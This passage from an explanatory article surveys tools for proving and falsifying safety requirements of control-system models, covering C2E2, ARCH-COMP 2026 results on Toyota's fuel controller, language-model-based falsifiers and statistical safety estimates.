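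C2E2, a tool from the University of Illinois, turns this into an algorithm. It covers the set of starting states with small balls and simulates from the centre of each, tracking numerical error so that the computed regions are certain to contain the true behaviour. It then uses the discrepancy function to widen each simulation into a tube. If the tube avoids all unsafe states, every start in that ball is safe. If the tube lies in the unsafe set, the tool has found a violation. Otherwise, it divides the ball into smaller ones and repeats the process.

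*Verification of Annotated Models from Executions* (Duggirala, Mitra and Viswanathan, 2013) required users to write the discrepancy functions themselves, which is hard for nonlinear systems. Two years later, Duggirala, Fan and colleagues added an algorithm that computes them during the simulation. It uses the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how each variable's rate of change responds to small changes in the others, to calculate an upper bound on how quickly neighbouring behaviours can separate over a short time.

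They tried it on a simplified fuel-control model from the same Toyota benchmark suite, with polynomial equations, four modes and five continuous variables, including the throttle angle. To their knowledge, no one had verified a model from the suite before. Of ten properties, C2E2 proved seven and found violations of three. Each proof took 50 to 53 simulations and 10 to 12 minutes, while finding each violation took at most four simulations and 45 seconds. One of the proved properties, which is close to the survey's requirement, is that when the throttle jumps from 0 to 60 degrees in normal mode, the ratio stays within 2% of its target from one to four seconds after the jump.

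That is a much stronger result than the survey's 10% bound with a still throttle. But the proof is exhaustive only over the starting states. Because there are infinitely many possible throttle signals, Duggirala and colleagues proved the properties only for two sets of driver behaviours chosen from the benchmark.

The model also left out the delays and look-up tables in Toyota's more detailed versions, features that cause trouble elsewhere too. C2E2 couldn't handle them, or requirements that involve an integral over time. Even for the simpler model, Fan, Duggirala and colleagues (2015) had to translate the original models into another Simulink format and encode each driver behaviour as a state machine, as they describe in *Progress on Powertrain Verification Challenge with C2E2*.

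When equations are missing or awkward, engineers can learn the discrepancy function from data. Fan, Qi and colleagues (2017), in *DryVR*, treated the simulator as a black box and estimated from its output how far behaviours drift apart, so an engineer needs to describe only how the system switches between modes. The method can handle models that C2E2 can't read, but its learning algorithm is probabilistic, so the bound could be wrong and the result lacks some of the certainty of a proof.

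### What proof tools could handle in 2026

The best recent evidence comes from ARCH-COMP, the yearly competition for falsification tools, which has categories for proof tools as well. In the nonlinear category, Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe six tools and seven benchmark problems. Four of the tools, Ariadne, CORA, DynIbex and JuliaReach, numerically compute a set that contains every reachable state. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover, and PRoTECT searches for barrier certificates. Six of the benchmarks have between two and ten variables:

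| Benchmark | Variables | Times of the numerical tools | KeYmaera X | PRoTECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predators and prey | 2 | 1.6–81 s | Proved a related property | No result |
| Chemical reaction, hardest setting | 3 | 217–6,432 s | 0.2 s | No result |
| Spacecraft approaching a station | 4 | 37–141 s; Ariadne failed | No result | No result |
| Coupled oscillators | 5 | 0.4–1,028 s; Ariadne failed | Simplified version only | 338 s |
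| Enzyme activity, largest starting set | 7 | 0.9–1,820 s | Simplified version only | 4.4 s |
| Car avoiding collisions | 10 | 32–573 s; Ariadne has no result | No result | No result |

The number of variables is a poor guide to how hard a model is to verify. JuliaReach handled the seven-variable enzyme model in about a second but needed 217 seconds for the three-variable reaction, in which some changes happen far faster than others. A larger starting set can also make verification harder. When the organisers made the enzyme model's starting ranges ten times wider, DynIbex's time rose from 12 seconds to 1,820, and it had to split the starting set into 64 pieces.

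The theorem prover KeYmaera X gave either excellent or very limited results. It needed only 0.2 seconds for the chemical reaction because the sum of the three concentrations never changes, which it could prove exactly for every choice of the reaction's constants. The enzyme model has no such shortcut, and KeYmaera X used 23 million proof steps to cover a tenth of a time unit out of the 20 required. PRoTECT, by contrast, found barrier certificates proving that the enzyme model stays safe forever, which is more than the benchmark requires.

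Some of the successes come with conditions. JuliaReach doesn't support disturbances that vary over time, so in the car benchmark it treated them as unknown constants, which makes the problem easier. PRoTECT's certificate for the oscillators is valid only within a small numerical tolerance. The spacecraft benchmark originally limited speed near the station to 0.05 metres per second, but a counterexample showed that the design couldn't meet that limit. The organisers raised it to 0.055, and three tools then proved that the design meets the new limit.

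These are proofs about important systems, including a car with sensor noise and a spacecraft that may abort its approach at any time within a half-hour window. The systems are still small compared with an industrial engine model, and none of the seven benchmarks is the fuel controller. Little changed from 2025 to 2026. Geretti (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Nonlinear Dynamics*, lists the same tools apart from PRoTECT, and the 2026 results for the enzyme model were nearly identical to those from 2025.

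Theorem provers also have their own category, which includes systems with unspecified parameters and games between a controller and an opponent. According to the summary in EasyChair's *ARCH26* (2026), the benchmarks have three modes, in which the prover works alone, receives hints, or checks a proof scripted by a person. The last two exist because finding a proof often still takes human expertise.

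### An industrial comparison from 2019

Benchmarks chosen by tool developers may not resemble what companies build. Nejati, Gaaloul and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Model Testing and Model Checking for Finding Requirements Violations*, instead used 11 Simulink models from a large aerospace and defence company. The models ranged from 57 to 1,549 blocks and included an autopilot, a neural network and a monitor for redundant sensors. The company had planted faults in them based on mistakes it had seen in practice, and it used the models to assess vendors' tools without telling the vendors where the faults were.

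Nejati and colleagues compared a search-based testing method, similar to the falsification loop, with QVTrace, a commercial model checker. QVTrace translated the model and the requirement into logical constraints and passed them to a solver, which either proved that the model met the requirement or produced a counterexample. They left out Simulink Design Verifier, QVTrace's main competitor, because the MathWorks licence doesn't allow users to publish such comparisons.

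They concluded that model checking and testing complement each other and that engineers should combine them. Model checking can prove that a requirement holds, but industrial models often contain third-party code or trigonometric and exponential functions that are hard to translate for a solver. Testing avoids this difficulty because it only has to run the model. They had a stake in both methods, since some of them had developed the testing approach and two worked for QRA, the company behind QVTrace.

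The comparison is less informative about engines than its industrial origin suggests. Nine of the 11 models were open-loop, with no feedback from a plant (the physical system that the software is supposed to control), and model checkers are best suited to such models. Only the autopilot and a controller for two connected water tanks included a plant.

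## How falsification has performed since 2016

The 2016 survey rated the maturity of each technique on a scale of 1 to 5:

| Rating | Meaning | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Commercial product with full support | Reactis, TestWeaver, Simulink Design Verifier's test generator and verifier |
| 4 | Ready for industry but not sold commercially | S-TaLiRo, Breach |
| 3 | Can handle some industrial models | RRT-REX |
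| 2 | Takes significant effort from the user | Multiple shooting, the method behind S3CAM |
| 1 | Academic implementation | Lyapunov analysis, contraction analysis |

TestWeaver was the only falsification tool with a 5. According to Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan, its users have to divide the inputs and the timeline into steps and work out for themselves which variables are most sensitive.

S-TaLiRo and Breach are still in use, mostly as foundations for newer tools. S-TaLiRo now has a Python version, Ψ-TaLiRo. Two other entrants in the 2026 competition, ARIsTEO and ATheNA, build on the original S-TaLiRo. Among the remaining entrants, ForeSee runs on Breach, and FlexiFal uses Breach to compute robustness. Neither RRT-REX nor S3CAM entered in 2025 or 2026.

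### Cases from industry

In his 2019 talk, Deshmukh described two cases in which falsification helped Toyota's control designers. One was the controller for airflow through the fuel-cell stack of the Mirai, Toyota's hydrogen car. The model had more than 7,000 Simulink blocks, and his group's tool SITAR found inputs that made the airflow overshoot its limit. The other was the prototype diesel controller whose worst overshoot took seven hours to find. The engineers used Breach and S-TaLiRo together, and Deshmukh called the result a rare bug.

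The Mirai model ran five times slower than real time, so simulating a 50-second drive would take over four minutes, and simulating 1,500 such drives would take more than four days. When a model is this slow, the number of simulations a tool needs matters more than almost anything else about the tool.

People who developed the tools reported both cases, on a single slide. Deshmukh gave no simulation counts and no comparison with random search or with the designers' own tests. The cases are good evidence that falsification can find faults in large industrial models, but little evidence that a simpler method would have missed those faults. The trial by Yamaguchi and colleagues at Toyota's parent company included a comparison, but with a planted fault. Outside the car industry, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues used falsification to test an insulin-pump controller that had been through outpatient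 trials. Sankaranarayanan also helped develop S-TaLiRo.

### How the competition works

The falsification category of ARCH-COMP makes it easier to compare tools. Eight tools took part in 2026. Khandait and colleagues asked each team to try to falsify every requirement ten times, because most of the tools make random choices. Each attempt could use up to 1,500 simulations. The teams ran their tools on their own computers, so the organisers compare numbers of simulations instead of running times.

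Teams also submit the inputs that they say cause failures. Khandait ran these through a separate checker, which tests whether each input is within the allowed range and breaks the requirement. The checker wrongly rejected some of ARIsTEO's inputs to the fuel controller because the file format had rounded the throttle angle up to exactly 61.2 degrees, just outside the range.

The organisers also include a random baseline, which the 2016 survey lacked. They offer most problems in two versions, one in which teams choose the form of the input signal and one in which all teams use the same form. The second version is better for comparing search methods, because the form of the signal can determine whether a tool finds a violation.

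The average number of simulations covers only successful attempts, so it can make an unreliable tool look efficient. On one requirement about a line of five cars, ATheNA averaged 47 simulations and random search 397, but ATheNA succeeded in only three of ten attempts and random search in six.

### The fuel controller in 2026

The competition uses Toyota's fuel-control model with different settings from the survey. The throttle holds ten successive values over 50 seconds, and the engine speed is constant between 900 and 1,100 revolutions per minute, where the survey allowed up to 4,000. There are three requirements:

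- AFC27: after the throttle jumps between below 8.8 degrees and above 40 degrees, in either direction, the air-fuel ratio must stay within 0.8% of its target from one to five seconds later.
- AFC29: the ratio must stay within 0.7% of its target from second 11 to second 50.
- AFC33: the limit and period are the same as in AFC29, but the throttle is between 61.2 and 81.2 degrees, which puts the controller in its high-power mode.

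AFC29 is closest to the survey's requirement, but its limit is about a third of the survey's 2%, so a much smaller deviation counts as a failure. The table shows the number of successful attempts out of ten, with the average number of simulations in brackets.

| Tool | AFC27 | AFC29 | AFC33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0 | 10 (25.1) | 0 |
| ARIsTEO | 10 (5.9) | 10 (3.5) | 0 |
| ATheNA | 9 (242.2) | 10 (16.4) | 0 |
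| FlexiFal | 10 (32.6) | 10 (200) | 10 (170) |
| ForeSee | 10 (2.5) | 10 (1) | 10 (1) |
| GLLMPro | 10 (1.3) | 10 (1.1) | No result |
| Ψ-TaLiRo | 10 (101.8) | 10 (9.1) | 0 |

The checker confirmed eight of FlexiFal's ten failures on AFC27. The other two entrants, CRLFal and FalCAuN, have no results for this model.

Random search falsified AFC29 every time, after 25 simulations on average, so roughly one input in 25 causes a failure. Falsifying AFC29 is therefore weak evidence that a tool is effective. FlexiFal needed eight times as many simulations as random search because it first collects data to learn from.

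AFC27 is better evidence that guidance helps. Random search failed to falsify it in 15,000 attempts, while five tools falsified it every time. Ψ-TaLiRo's figures are especially informative because it samples 100 inputs before using the results to guide its search. On AFC29 it succeeded after about nine simulations, before guidance began. On AFC27 it typically found no violation in the first 100 inputs, then succeeded almost as soon as the guided search started.

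On AFC33, ForeSee found a failure in its first simulation in all ten attempts. It had no scores yet to guide the search, so it must have started from a lucky or well-chosen input, possibly one with extreme values. Ramezani (2022), in *On Optimization-Based Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, notes that extreme inputs often break requirements, and she designed a search method that tries them first. Uniform random search rarely produces them because it would have to pick values near the limit at many control points at once.

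FlexiFal falsified AFC33 with a different method. Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025) describe the tool in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*. It uses simulation data to build an approximation of the system that takes little compute to run. For the competition they used a decision tree, which predicts robustness by checking a series of conditions, such as whether the third throttle value is above 70. The tool finds the branch with the lowest predicted robustness and simulates inputs from the ranges that lead there. If none of them violates the requirement, it adds the new data and builds another tree.

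### No overall winner

Khandait and colleagues declined to name a winner, and the results support that decision. In all ten attempts, CRLFal, which learns by trial and error which input to apply next, found a violation of the requirement that a car stay below a speed of 120, while random search always failed. But on a requirement that combines engine speed and vehicle speed, random search succeeded ten times out of ten, Ψ-TaLiRo six times and ARIsTEO four. A guided search can do worse than a random one if its scores lead it away from the failure.

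Some of the results also depend on human help. ATheNA's developers studied each model and wrote a separate hint for every requirement. For AFC27, the hint steers the search towards lowering one throttle value as far as possible while keeping the values on either side above 40 degrees. This almost describes the failure, and it counted for 80% of the score ATheNA was minimising. FlexiFal's developers chose the size of its first data set by trial and error, looking for the smallest one that still worked.

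An engineer with a new model wouldn't know these settings in advance. The tools can still be useful, because engineers often know a lot about their designs and ATheNA lets them use that knowledge. But ATheNA's nine successes on AFC27 mainly reflect how well its developers understood the model.

### Language models as search tools

Two of the 2026 systems replace the numerical optimiser with a large language model. GLLMPro, which entered the competition, gives GPT-5 the requirement, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the robustness of earlier attempts. GPT-5 proposes up to eight inputs at a time, and GLLMPro simulates those that are valid and that it has not already tried.

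LLM-Falsifier, by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, prompts a language model for one input at a time. They mainly used GPT-5 mini. They compared it with the tools from the 2025 competition on 21 requirements, ranking tools by number of successes and then by average number of simulations. LLM-Falsifier came first on 14, including two ties. On six requirements, the first simulation failed in every attempt. They did not test it on the fuel controller model.

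The language model has an advantage because it can use the meanings of the signals. A conventional optimiser receives ten numbers and must run simulations to find out which ones make the car go faster. A language model given the words "throttle", "brake" and "speed" can infer that full throttle and no braking will break a speed limit. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested this with a smaller model, GPT-5 nano. Given only numbered inputs and scores, it needed an average of 25.2 simulations to break the speed limit of 120 and failed in one attempt out of ten. Given the names and the requirement, it needed an average of 1.4 and always succeeded.

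More detailed feedback helped on harder problems. On the requirement that combines a slow engine with a speed limit of 35, GPT-5 nano needed an average of 33.9 simulations when the prompt contained only names. The average fell to 9.7 when the prompt also included the output signals and the moment that determined the robustness.

But names can also mislead. On one requirement for the line of five cars, GPT-5 nano succeeded in all ten attempts without names and in only five with them. In the competition, GLLMPro succeeded seven times on the same requirement, while random search succeeded ten times.

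LLM-Falsifier never found a violation of four of the requirements. Two concern gear changes, where robustness moves in steps and often stays the same when the input changes. The other two involve neural networks, one that positions a magnet and one that controls a steam condenser. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues allowed only 100 simulations per attempt to save money, but that limit probably doesn't fully explain the failures, because FReaK, the strongest tool in 2025, found violations of all four in an average of 2 to 45 simulations, depending on the requirement. On an easier version of the magnet requirement, LLM-Falsifier succeeded in one of ten attempts, while random search always succeeded.

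The benchmark models and their requirements have been public for years, so a language model may also have seen them in training, along with advice on how to violate the requirements. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues don't discuss this among their limitations. Their experiment with signal names can't show whether the language model relied on memory, because names would help it recognise a familiar benchmark as well as reason about a car. A new benchmark model with ordinary signal names would be a better test.

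A search that tries extreme values first would be another useful comparison. Full throttle with no braking is one such input, so a few lines of code might match the language model on the speed limit. Such a search would be less likely to match it on the requirement that needs a fast car and a slow engine, because that input has to be chosen more carefully.

Using a language model in these tools makes the most sense when simulations are slow. GPT-5 mini took about 82 seconds per round on the car model, and many older tools can run a lot of simulations in that time if each one is fast. For a system as slow to simulate as the Mirai controller, a minute of language-model computation is worthwhile if it saves several simulations. The results should also improve with better language models. GPT-5 mini, with more reasoning, falsified one of the hardest car-following requirements in all ten attempts,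 while GPT-5 nano did so once.

### What a failed search tells an engineer

If an engineer tries 15,000 random inputs and none fails, a failing input may still exist, but the share of failing inputs is probably small. If that share were 0.02%, the chance that all 15,000 would pass would be 0.9998 to the power of 15,000, or about 5%. The engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about one input in 5,000 fails.

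The random search on AFC33 had this result, yet ForeSee broke the requirement on its first try. Both results can be right, because a failure may occupy a tiny part of the input space and still be easy to reach for somebody who knows where to look. The share of inputs that fail also depends on how the engineer samples them. Drivers don't choose throttle angles uniformly at random, so an input that is rare in the test may be common on the road.

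Part-X, an algorithm in Ψ-TaLiRo, is designed to estimate this share more efficiently. It divides the input space into boxes and uses the simulations in each box to predict robustness at untested inputs. It keeps splitting the boxes where the prediction is unclear, then estimates how much of the whole space has negative robustness, with lower and upper bounds at 95% confidence. The method assumes that robustness changes continuously within small regions.

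For the steam condenser, Part-X found no failure in ten attempts and put both bounds at zero when teams could choose the form of the input. In *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*, Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025) report that FReaK succeeded in all ten attempts on the same requirement, after 45 simulations on average. FReaK learns a simplified model of the system, computes which states that model can reach, and solves for the input with the lowest robustness. The input could vary between 3.99 and 4.01 for both tools, but they may have used different numbers of control points, so FReaK could have had signals available that Part-X did not search.

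AFC33 doesn't have this problem, because every team had to use the same form of throttle signal. Part-X again found no failure and gave bounds of zero on the share of failing inputs, although ForeSee and FlexiFal found inputs that violated the requirement every time. An estimated share of zero doesn't mean that no failing input exists, because a single point has no volume and a very small region can have a volume that rounds to zero.

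Some of the bounds are wrong even as estimates of the share of inputs that fail. One requirement is that a car must stay in second gear for at least 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. With the fixed form of input, random search found a violation after 74 simulations on average, which suggests that more than 1% of inputs fail. Part-X also found a violation in every attempt but gave bounds of exactly zero. The estimate may have failed because a gear is a whole number, so the robustness jumps instead of changing smoothly.

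For AFC27, Part-X erred in the other direction, estimating that between 59% and 73% of inputs fail. If that were right, random search would have found a failure almost immediately, but it never found one. The checker also confirmed none of the failures Part-X reported for this requirement. Khandait and colleagues chose not to analyse the bounds in depth, and the bounds aren't a reliable measure of safety.

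### Systems that learn

The steam condenser illustrates a problem that Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan raised in their book chapter. Engineers increasingly use neural networks to interpret camera images or control devices, but people can't read a network's rules the way they can read a program.

Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan treat perception and control separately. For perception, the requirement itself is hard to write. A limit on the air-fuel ratio fits on one line, but nobody has an equally simple formula for recognising a pedestrian in every image. The neural networks are also too large for most proof tools. Falsification can still work, for instance by generating street scenes in which the correct answer is known and searching for one that the network gets wrong. But they called the number of simulations and the time required "astronomically high".

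Networks that control a device are usually much smaller, and early attempts at proof were more successful with them. One of the studies they review combined simulations with dReal, as the proof for the fuel controller did, to find a barrier certificate for a neural controller and its plant.

In his 2019 talk, Deshmukh also suggested using temporal logic to make machine learning easier to understand. He called machine learning "pretty barbaric", perhaps too much so, and proposed to "civilize" it. One method uses templates like those in requirement mining, such as "the signal rises faster than h and soon afterwards falls faster than h". A program fits the template to each recording and groups recordings with similar values. An engineer can then tell from a group's formula that it describes, say, signals with sharp spikes.

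By 2025, Deshmukh's talk on safe autonomy had "statistical reasoning" in its title. Conformal prediction is a common form of such reasoning. In a simple version, an engineer runs 99 simulations under randomly drawn conditions and notes the lowest robustness. If the conditions for the next simulation are drawn in the same way, all 100 simulations are equally likely to have the lowest robustness, so the new one has at most a 1% chance of falling below the other 99. If the lowest robustness among the 99 was positive, the chance of a failure is also at most 1%. The engineer can calculate this limit without knowing anything about the network inside the system.

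The guarantee holds only if the new conditions resemble the old ones. If the engineer simulated only dry summer roads, the 1% doesn't apply to a car driving on snow. It also doesn't apply to the inputs a falsification tool chooses, because the tool looks for inputs that are likely to cause a failure.
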